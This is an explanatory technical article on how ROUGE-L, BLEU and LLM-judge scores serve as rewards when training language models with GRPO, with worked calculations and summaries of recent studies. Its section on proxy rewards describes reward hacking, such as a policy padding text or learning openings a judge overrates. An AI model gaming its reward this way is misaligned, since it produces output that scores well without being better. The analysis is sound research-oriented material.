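# ROUGE-L and LLM judges as rewards for training open-ended text generation

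## Background: how a score trains a model to write

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several texts, a grader scores each one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can check whether the answer is right. Stories, explanations and advice can't be checked this way, so researchers have used other scores. One is ROUGE-L, a fixed formula that measures how many words a text shares, in order, with an example answer. Another comes from a second language model instructed to judge the text. Most of the models trained with these scores have been small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

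### One prompt, two good answers

Take the prompt "Explain tides to a six-year-old." Here is one good answer:

The Moon pulls on the Earth, and the sea bulges up towards it. As the Earth spins, your beach moves through the bulge and the water comes in.

And here is another:

> Remember when waves flattened our sandcastle after lunch? That happened because the Moon pulls on every ocean, so twice a day the waves reach higher, then slide back.

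Either answer would suit a child, but they share only the words "the", "Moon" and "it". Changing "Moon" to "wind" in the first answer makes it wrong, even though 27 of its 28 words still match the original.

The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it generates text by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities. A text sampled for a prompt during training is called a rollout, and the number a grader gives it is the reward. Some graders need a reference, an example answer written by a person or a stronger model, to compare with the rollout. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) took some of the prompts and references for *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* from a Reddit forum where people explain things as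 if to a five-year-old.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the ways this setting is simpler than a typical reinforcement learning problem, such as learning to play a game. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so what the policy writes doesn't affect which prompt it gets next. The whole text also gets a single reward, so a low score for an explanation of tides doesn't show which sentence lowered it.

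A grader can check a sum or a program without judging quality, by comparing the final answer with a key or running the program against tests. Even these checks can fail. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". They cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. A better checker can fix these errors because two numbers are either equal or not. There is no comparable fact about whether an answer to the tides prompt is good. Requiring an exact match with the first answer would reject the sandcastle and every other good explanation, and nobody could list them all in advance. For this reason, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends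 using a model rather than a rule as the grader wherever the output is open-ended.

### One step of GRPO

With any grader, training needs an algorithm that uses the scores to update the policy. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The older method, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and credits a text for scoring above the prediction. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of several rollouts sampled for the same prompt.

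A step begins with the policy writing a group of G rollouts for one prompt. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64; Li and colleagues used groups of four. The grader scores each rollout. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The result is the rollout's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

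The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four explanations of tides earn rewards of 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24. The mean is 0.225, so the rewards differ from it by −0.015, −0.005, 0.005 and 0.015. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 0.0112, gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The table shows this case, one where a different grader gives the same four texts 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and two more.

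| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.225 | 0.0112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.80 | 0.358 | 0.256 | −0.62, −0.58, −0.54, 1.73 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The two graders produce identical advantages. Adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The advantages depend on the order of the scores and, as the lopsided group with one 0.80 shows, their relative spacing. A grader whose scores fall in a narrow range therefore affects the policy as strongly as one that uses the whole range.

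(The exact figures depend on a convention. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G inside the standard deviation turns 1.34 and 0.45 into 1.16 and 0.39. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.)

The gap between 0.21 and 0.24 may be an accident, say of which synonym the reference happens to contain, but the division makes it count as much as a large gap. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out. The best rollout would then have an advantage of 0.015 under the first grader and 0.3 under the second, so the second would push the model twenty times harder. Neither choice is obviously right for writing, because nobody knows in advance whether a small difference in score reflects a difference in quality.

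If every rollout in a group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group, because no rollout lies above or below the mean. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that another variant, DAPO, discards such groups. Ties are a practical concern for any grader that scores in whole numbers, since it may give 4 out of 5 to all four decent explanations in a group.

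An advantage therefore compares a text only with the others in its group. If all four explanations are poor, the best one still gets an advantage of 1.34. So a grader for GRPO only has to rank a few texts by the same model on the same subject.

The update multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes that text more likely. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good sentence or a clumsy one. Clipping and a KL penalty keep the policy from moving too far. For clipping, GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy sampled the text, and stops giving credit once the ratio leaves a set range. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, a token in a good rollout gets no further credit after its probability has risen by a fifth. The KL penalty is based on the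 KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen earlier copy. Papers call that copy the "reference model", but it is unrelated to a reference answer.

Standard GRPO averages its objective over the tokens of each rollout, so a token in a long text gets a smaller update than a token in a short text with the same advantage. A long bad answer is therefore penalised less per token, and the objective can favour ever longer responses. Dr. GRPO also changes this averaging for that reason. When a policy trained with standard GRPO starts to ramble, the grader may not be the only cause.

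### Three kinds of grader

An overlap metric is a fixed formula that scores a text by the words it shares with a reference. The main ones are ROUGE-L and BLEU. They need no training, take almost no compute, and always give the same score to the same text and reference. They can't score a text without a reference, and they can give a good answer a low score if it shares few words with the reference.

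A reward model is a neural network that learns from preference data to output a number directly. In the standard recipe, which Lambert sets out, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score r. Training adjusts it so that the scores predict the annotators' choices through

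P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of 1 between the scores means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Only the gap enters the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the mean score anyway, and DeepSeekMath notes that GRPO and this kind of scoring fit together well.

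An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to write a verdict or score for a text, often after writing out its reasoning. A program then extracts the number from its answer. The judge may be given a reference text, a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), or only the text and the prompt that produced it.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Lambert files judges under "generative reward modeling", and other authors use "reward model" for anything that supplies a reward. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that people who build evaluation metrics and people who build reward models do much the same work under different terms, and finds that citations from one field to the other make up less than 10% of the total. Some graders also share features of more than one category. PrefBERT, a small network built by Li and colleagues, compares a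 text with a reference as an overlap metric does, but it learned to score from texts rated 1 to 5 for quality. It belongs with the reward models because it outputs a number directly.

An LLM judge is much more expensive to run than a formula. Li and colleagues had 29,536 training prompts, so one pass through them with four rollouts per prompt requires about 118,000 scores. A formula computes these quickly, but an LLM judge has to read each text and write an evaluation of it. Li and colleagues give this expense as a reason for wanting a smaller grader.

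### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A parent wants an explanation that the child follows, and none of the three graders measures that. Each supplies a proxy reward, the score that training optimises in place of the quality it stands for. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward while that quality stays the same or falls. A policy trained on an overlap metric might learn to string together words that appear in most references about the sea. One trained with an LLM judge might learn to write a warm, confident opening that the judge overrates regardless of what follows.

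Researchers were training translation and summarisation systems on overlap metrics by about 2016. Gehrmann recounts that some of those systems produced text that scored very well but was not fluent.

Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples it trained on and worse on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward earns higher reward on new prompts too. Typically, the proxy reward and the quality rise together for a while, then the quality peaks and declines while the reward keeps rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it.

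A grader can be wrong quite often without the policy learning to exploit its errors. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from systematic ones. When rewards are simply right or wrong and the errors are random, the learning signal is multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate (the share of bad texts the grader accepts) minus the share of good texts it rejects. If both rates are 20%, the signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength, so the policy mostly just learns more slowly. A systematic error depends on some property of the text, such as an opening phrase, and the policy can learn to produce that property. This can happen only if the property appears in some rollouts, since a phrase that no rollout contains never earns a reward. Most of the studies behind this distinction concern tasks with correct answers, but the reasoning does not depend on that.

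### Grading texts and training on the grades

Someone choosing a grader to train a model needs to know whether training on its scores will produce texts that people prefer. The obvious test is to count how often the grader agrees with people on pairs of answers they have already compared, but this measures agreement only on fixed texts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the discrepancy between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy it produces.

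A grader with good agreement on a benchmark may still be a poor reward for training. The benchmark's texts are fixed, while the policy's texts change with every update and may become unlike any the grader was tested on. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Training also favors whatever scores well, including texts that the grader scores too high by mistake, so an error that affects one benchmark text in a thousand can end up in every text the policy writes.

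*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives the policy's texts nearly equal scores, no matter how accurately it ranks them, and that different starting policies can therefore need different reward models. The proof applies to raw rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would undo a change of scale but cannot separate texts with equal scores.

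Experiments support this worry. In *R-Align* (2026), two LLM judges with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks each supplied the rewards for training an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on a general benchmark tended, if anything, to produce smaller improvements. Accuracy on prompts close to the training prompts was a much better predictor of improvement. That comparison used another reward model in place of human judgments, so it is weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

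A rising reward curve doesn't show that a model is writing better, because the curve also rises under reward hacking. To compare rewards, researchers can train copies of one policy on different rewards and have people, or a judge that gave none of the rewards, compare the outputs. Li and colleagues did this with two models, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on ROUGE-L, on a metric of similarity in meaning, on a reward model and on PrefBERT. GPT-4 and human annotators then rated the results.

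## Computing a ROUGE-L reward and what it measures

ROUGE-L, one of the rewards Li and colleagues trained on, predates GRPO by twenty years. Lin (2004) proposed it in *ROUGE* to evaluate summaries automatically at the Document Understanding Conference, where even a simple manual evaluation would have taken more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and the L stands for longest common subsequence.

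Lin compared the metric's scores with human judgments of how much of one human-written summary's content each machine summary covered. The scores and judgments were averaged over each system's summaries, so the test showed how well ROUGE-L ranks systems by coverage. It did not show whether ROUGE-L can rank four texts for the same prompt by quality, which is what GRPO needs. Researchers adopted it as a reward anyway, since any function that turns a text into a number can serve as one. RL4LMs, a training library introduced in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), included ROUGE and BLEU among its ready-made rewards.

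### Finding the longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting any number of words and keeping the rest in order. The longest common subsequence of two texts is the longest one that both contain. Its words don't have to be next to each other in either text.

Suppose the reference is "the river flooded the village after the dam broke" and the policy writes "when the dam failed water covered the village". Both contain "the dam" and "the village", but in opposite orders, so no common subsequence can include all four words. To find the longest common subsequence, a program fills in a table with a row for each word of the policy's text and a column for each word of the reference. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence up to that point in both texts. If the row's word and the column's word are the same, the cell is one more than the cell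 diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise, it is the larger of the cell above and the cell to the left. Cells outside the table count as zero.

| | the | river | flooded | the | village | after | the | dam | broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| when | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dam | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| failed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
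| water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| covered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| village | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The bottom right cell gives the answer, 3. The matching words are "the", "the" and "village", so two of the three carry almost no meaning. This table has 72 cells, and a table for two texts of 500 words each would have 250,000, which is still little work for a computer.

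### From matched words to a score

Let L be the length of the longest common subsequence, m the number of words in the reference and n the number in the policy's text. Recall is the share of the reference that the text matches, R = L/m. Precision is the share of the text that matches the reference, P = L/n. ROUGE-L combines them in an F-score:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

Values of β above 1 favour recall and values below 1 favour precision, as *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) explains. For the conference, Lin set β so high that only recall counted. The usual value now is 1, according to *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026), and the formula then simplifies to

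F = 2L / (m + n)

The paraphrase has 8 words and the reference 9, so its score is 6/17, or 0.35. The false sentence "the river never flooded the village after the dam broke" has 10 words and contains the whole reference in order, so L is 9 and the score is 18/19, or 0.95.

### Negation, paraphrase and word order

Inserting one word into an exact copy of an m-word reference gives a score of 2m/(2m + 1), whatever the word is, so "never" lowers the score only as much as "suddenly" would. A single false word lowers the score less in a longer text, and in a 100-word text the score would be 0.995. Replacing a word lowers the score only slightly more than inserting one. The explanation of tides still scores 0.96 with "wind" in place of "Moon".

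ROUGE-L gives no credit for synonyms. If the reference says "broke", then "failed" counts as a mismatch, just as an unrelated word would, and a text that rephrases everything matches little more than the function words. Even good human writing therefore gets low scores. *References Matter* (2025) scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same documents and found average ROUGE-L scores between 0.25 and 0.29 in three datasets. Low scores alone do no harm in GRPO, which compares outputs within a group, but a bad near-copy can outscore a good paraphrase in the same group.

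ROUGE-L accounts for word order only through the number of words that fall out of sequence. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, so the candidate closer in meaning scores higher. But "the gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, because the formula counts either "the gunman" or "police killed" and ignores the other pair.

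With longer sentences, ROUGE-L can score a sentence with the wrong meaning above a correct paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "The river flooded the village after the dam broke." "After the dam broke the river flooded the village" has the same nine words and the same meaning, but it scores 0.56 because only five words match in order. "The village flooded the river after the dam broke" reverses who flooded whom, but it scores 0.78 because seven words still match in order after the two nouns are swapped.

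Gaps between matches lower a ROUGE-L score only by adding words to the text. In Lin's example, where letters stand for words, the texts A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D get the same score against the reference A B C D E F G, although only the first keeps its matches together. Lin's paper also introduced ROUGE-W, which gives more credit to consecutive matches.

### Long and short texts

Recall alone would favour long texts, because adding words can create matches but never remove them. A list of every English word form, repeated nine times, would have perfect recall on the dam sentence. Precision alone would favour short texts, and the single word "the" would score perfectly. The F-score combines recall and precision, so it penalises both kinds of text.

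| Text | Words | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the village" | 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| "the river flooded the village" | 5 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| The reference itself | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The reference and 9 unmatched words | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The reference and 27 unmatched words | 36 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |

The two-word fragment narrowly beats the full and accurate paraphrase, which got 0.35.

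A text must also be about as long as the reference to score high. L can't exceed the length of the shorter text, so a text half or twice as long as the reference can't score above 0.67, however good it is.

When few words match, the pressure towards that length is weaker than it appears in the table. Since the score F is 2L/(m + n), extra words raise it whenever more than F/2 of them lengthen the common subsequence. At a score of 0.95, almost half of the added words must match. At 0.25, which is typical of human summaries, one in seven is enough. An added sentence may reach that share by matching "the", "and" and "of", so padding can raise the score in open-ended writing until it no longer adds new matches.

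### Tokenisation, stemming and sentence breaks

The software splits the text into words before matching them. By default, TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* replaces every character that is not a letter or digit with a space. This removes commas, minus signs, decimal points, and Markdown's asterisks and hash marks before the score is computed. Languages written without spaces between words need a different tokeniser, and Hugging Face lets users supply one.

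Stemming strips word endings, so "kill" and "killed" match and the score in Lin's example rises from 0.75 to 1. It doesn't match irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken", or synonyms. Hugging Face and TorchMetrics leave it off by default. Stopword removal deletes common words before scoring, so "the" would no longer earn credit. But if the list of common words included "never", the false sentence about the dam would score 1. Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation* omits this option, partly because the original list of about 600 words contained numbers and the names of days and months.

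Sentence breaks have a larger effect. Sentence-level ROUGE-L treats each text as one long sequence. Summary-level ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence between each reference sentence and every sentence of the generated text, then counts the reference words that appear in at least one of these subsequences. If the reference is "The dam broke. The river flooded the village." and the policy writes the same two sentences in the opposite order, the sentence-level score is 0.63 and the summary-level score is 1. The sentence-level version penalises this harmless change of order, but the summary-level version would give a story the same score after someone shuffled its sentences, so it is poorly suited to rewarding storytelling.

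In Google's package, these versions are rougeL and rougeLsum, and rougeLsum treats line breaks as sentence boundaries. A training script that calls rougeL therefore computes a different metric from the original software's summary-level score.

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) measured the effect of such settings by scoring a simple summariser, which copies an article's first three sentences, in ten different ways. On a scale of 0 to 100, stemming raised ROUGE-L by 1.3 points, removing the sentence breaks lowered it by 11.2, and reporting recall instead of the F-score raised it by 9.9. The top five models on the same dataset differed by only 0.5 points on average. The settings matter less within one GRPO training run than between published results, because a shift that affects every rollout equally makes no difference to GRPO. They still matter when they change which rollout scores highest, as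 the choice between sentence level and summary level can.

### Choosing the references

When there are several references, the standard procedure is to score the text against each and keep the highest score. Suppose the dam prompt had a second reference, "when the dam failed the village flooded". The paraphrase shares six words with it in order, so its score rises from 0.35 to 0.80. The false sentence still scores 0.95, because adding a reference can never lower the maximum. More references can therefore raise the scores of good answers that use other words, but they don't reduce the score of a near-copy that gets a fact wrong.

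Averaging over the references would give the paraphrase 0.58 and the false sentence 0.65. This narrows the gap but also penalises a text that closely follows one good answer and ignores the others. *References Matter* found that when the references changed, averaging ranked summarisation systems more consistently than taking the maximum did. In one of its datasets, BERTScore, a metric that compares word meanings with a neural network, was as consistent with one reference as the maximum was with five to ten.

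A third method, used in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), takes the highest recall and the highest precision separately, possibly from different references. A caption can therefore get a perfect score without matching any reference. For example, an eight-word caption would do so if it contained all of a four-word reference and its own words all appeared in order in a twenty-word reference. Its best score against either reference alone would be 0.67.

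ROUGE-L also needs reference answers, which people or models have to write. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained models with BLEU as the reward, using a pool of 50,000 prompts. People had written 45% of the references, and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. Generating a full new set cost $237 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $23 with DeepSeek-V3. A stronger model isn't automatically a better source. In a separate comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers to be scored, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. By the ROUGE-L formula, an answer of typical length could score at most 0.36 against Gemini's references and 0.77 against Claude's. *BLEUBERI* also found that BLEU agreed with human preferences less often when the references and answers differed more in length.

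### How BLEU differs

Several training studies use BLEU in place of ROUGE-L. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it in 2002 as a quick, cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. It counts runs of consecutive words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the text's single words that occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs that do, and so on up to four-word runs. Each word or run counts as matched at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the text is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c is the text's. Long texts need no separate penalty because unmatched words already lower the four shares.

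For the false sentence with "never", the shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7. Their product is 1/4, so BLEU is 0.71. The table compares the two metrics on all four versions of the dam sentence.

| Text | True? | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the river never flooded the village after the dam broke | No | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| the village flooded the river after the dam broke | No | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| after the dam broke the river flooded the village | Yes | 0.56 | 0.75 |
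| when the dam failed water covered the village | Yes | 0.35 | 0 |

BLEU ranks the reordered true sentence first, while ROUGE-L ranks it third, because moving a whole clause breaks few of the runs of words that BLEU counts. BLEU gives the paraphrase zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and a zero for any run length makes the whole product zero. Chang and colleagues apply smoothing, which replaces such zeros with small positive values.

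Much of what researchers learn about BLEU should apply to ROUGE-L, because both depend on the reference's wording and length, give no credit for synonyms, and don't measure factual accuracy. Chang and colleagues also found that the two metrics agreed with human preferences at similar rates.

Other findings about BLEU may not transfer to ROUGE-L. When there are several references, BLEU counts matching word sequences from any of them, so a text can combine pieces of different answers, whereas ROUGE-L normally uses only the score against the closest reference. Chang and colleagues attribute part of BLEU's success to its sensitivity to formatting, such as the structure of a JSON object (a standard data format), but ROUGE-L's usual tokenisation deletes brackets and quotation marks before scoring. Chang and colleagues trained one model on a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L but none on ROUGE-L alone.

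### What a fixed rule guarantees

Researchers often call these rewards "rule-based", but their scores are repeatable only while the software and settings stay the same. Grusky found that 76% of ROUGE software citations in published papers were to packages with scoring errors. One package switched stemming on by default in 2020, which changed its scores for the same texts. Another used a β of 1.2, apparently because its programmers had confused two settings of the original program. Anyone training on ROUGE-L should record the package, its version and its options.

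Speed is a second advantage. Chang and colleagues timed a fast version of BLEU at 0.0008 seconds per text and an 8-billion-parameter reward model at 0.039 seconds. At those speeds, the roughly 118,000 scores in one pass through Li and colleagues' training prompts would take a minute and a half with BLEU and 77 minutes with the reward model. ROUGE-L is calculated differently from BLEU, but it doesn't run a neural network either.

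Claims about an answer's quality also have no special effect on ROUGE-L. If a policy adds "this answer is accurate and complete", the sentence helps only where its words happen to match the reference. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* warns that with an imperfect neural metric, it is easy to find nonsense that scores highly.

Nonsense can also score well on ROUGE-L. "The river the village the dam" gets 0.80 against the dam sentence, more than twice the score of the accurate paraphrase. The policy never sees the reference during training, so it can't copy such fragments, but it can learn which words references tend to contain. *Why is ROUGE so popular?* (Reiter, 2022) describes a student whose summaries were full of invented facts. The student found this hard to accept because the ROUGE scores were good.

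Using ROUGE-L as a reward also assumes that texts closer to the reference are better. *References Matter* asked three computational linguistics students to rate summaries of 48 documents without knowing who had written them. Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.54 for the human summaries. If those human summaries were the references, ROUGE-L would lower Claude's score for every difference in wording, including those that made its summaries more coherent.

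## Turning an LLM judge into a reward

An LLM judge can accept both explanations of tides and reject the one about the wind, which ROUGE-L can't do. But a judge writes text, and GRPO needs a number for each rollout, so using a judge means deciding what to ask it, what to show it and how to convert its answer into a reward. These decisions affect the cost of training and the quality of the policy.

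### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest request is for a single score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges rate each answer from 0 to 9. Whole numbers often tie, so the reward was the judge's expected score instead of the number it wrote:

s = Σ x · p(x)

Here x runs over the ten possible scores, and p(x) is the probability that the judge writes x, rescaled so that the ten probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the judge assigns 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the sandcastle explanation of tides, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the other explanation. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.2 and 6.8, so the two answers no longer tie.

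Verdict probabilities are less useful when the judge writes out its reasoning first. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) reports that nearly all the probability then often falls on one verdict, presumably because the reasoning has already determined the verdict.

A judge can also compare two rollouts and pick the better one. Each rollout's reward is then the fraction of the others in its group that it beats. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, so this takes 28 judgments per prompt instead of eight. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half, and the reward curve stays flat even while the policy improves. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

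To turn a rubric into a reward, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use the standard formula:

r = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

The weight of criterion k is wₖ, and zₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Undesirable features have negative weights, which the denominator leaves out, so a perfect answer scores 1. A rubric for the tides prompt might give 5 points for naming the Moon's pull, 3 for using words a six-year-old knows, 2 for an example from the child's life and −4 for a false statement. An answer that names the Moon's pull in simple words but gives no example scores 8/10, or 0.8. A false statement would lower that to 0.4. The judge has to report whether the false statement is present, not whether the answer is good, and Zhang and colleagues' prompt explains this with several examples.

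All these rewards apply to the whole text. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the rubric reward among the tokens, using gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the judge's verdict. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 55.0, compared with 53.9 for the best method that gave each text a single reward. The technique needs access to the judge's parameters, so it doesn't work with a judge available only through an API.

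### Showing the judge other answers

A judge can score an answer without a reference, but including another answer in its prompt gives it a basis for comparison. In *RankBuffer* (2026), the judge sees several stored answers to the same prompt, ordered from worst to best, and decides where a new rollout belongs among them. The trained policy scored 82.8 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. When the training judge saw only labels for the stored answers and not their text, the score fell to 51.9.

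A judge can't sensibly place a rollout among answers it hasn't read, so that drop doesn't measure the value of a reference. A policy trained on plain scores from 0 to 10, without any stored answers, reached 72.7. This is a fairer comparison, but it changes both the form of the reward and the contents of the prompt.

Example answers can also help indirectly if they are used to write the rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o as a judge on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Without a rubric, it picked the better answer 55.6% of the time. A rubric written from the prompt alone lowered this to 42.9%, while one written from the prompt and sample answers raised it to 66.8%.

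A criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. If every rollout in a GRPO group meets it, it adds the same amount to every reward, so it has no effect on the advantages. Shen and colleagues therefore split any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers meet into narrower ones. They also discard criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and remove near-duplicates. With these changes and adjusted weights, accuracy reached 73.3%.

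The weights matter because overlapping criteria count the same quality more than once. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a rubric picks the wrong answer, which falls as this ratio rises:

(wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Here w contains the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion points towards the better answer, and Σ describes how large the criteria's errors are and how they are correlated. If a rubric has one criterion, adding a second that is equally informative, with independent errors and the same weight, doubles the ratio, while adding an exact duplicate leaves it unchanged.

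A rubric helps less once a judge has been fine-tuned for the task. Liu and colleagues found that a rubric raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with a stronger model from 42 to 61 before fine-tuning, but only from 88 to 90 afterwards, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The policy still learned to exploit the judge.

### True/false verdicts and tied rewards

A rubric with true/false verdicts can produce only a limited number of different rewards. Four equally weighted criteria allow five rewards, so a group of eight rollouts must contain ties.

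Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group of eight rollouts with rewards of 0.8 (six times), 0.6 and 0. The six equal rewards mean that 15 of the group's 28 pairs are tied, or 53.6%. GRPO can still learn from this group, but the six tied rollouts all get the same advantage, 0.47, so the update can't favour the best of them over the worst. The other two get −0.28 and −2.56, so the update mainly moves the policy away from the answer that scored 0.

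A judge can instead rate each criterion from 0 to 10, giving partial credit. This allows many more reward values, but the difference between a 6 and a 7 may be as likely to come from noise as from quality.

### Which format trains a better policy?

Zhang and colleagues tested these choices by training two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with groups of eight rollouts. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Each policy trained on about 17,000 medical or 16,000 scientific questions. It then answered 500 new questions from the same collection, plus questions from a separate benchmark, HealthBench for medicine or ResearchQA for science. A held-out judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers against rubrics. Two policies, two training judges and four tests gave 16 comparisons for each choice of format.

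By default, the judge evaluated one criterion per call, writing a critique and then giving a true/false verdict. The table shows how often each change to this default produced a higher score. The last column comes from a smaller experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size.

| Change | All comparisons (of 16) | 3B judge (of 8) | 20B judge (of 8) | 7B policy (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
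| Ratings instead of true/false | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Verdict before critique | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| No critique | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| All criteria in one call | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings and beat true/false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons. Winning 10 of 16 is weak evidence on its own, since there is a 23% chance of getting at least 10 heads in 16 tosses of a fair coin. The differences were also small, with 13 of the 16 below 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But seven of the ten wins came with the larger judge, which suggests the benefit depends on the judge.

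This comparison changed the order of critique and verdict as well as the scale, because the default true/false prompt puts the critique first and the rating prompt puts the score first. When true/false verdicts also came first, ratings still won seven of eight comparisons with the 20-billion-parameter judge, but none of eight with the 3-billion-parameter judge. The larger judge apparently benefited from the finer scale, while the smaller one did better with true/false verdicts.

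Of the three critique formats, giving the verdict before the critique did best or tied for best in 12 of 16 settings, including all eight with the smaller judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it, which can't happen when the verdict comes first.

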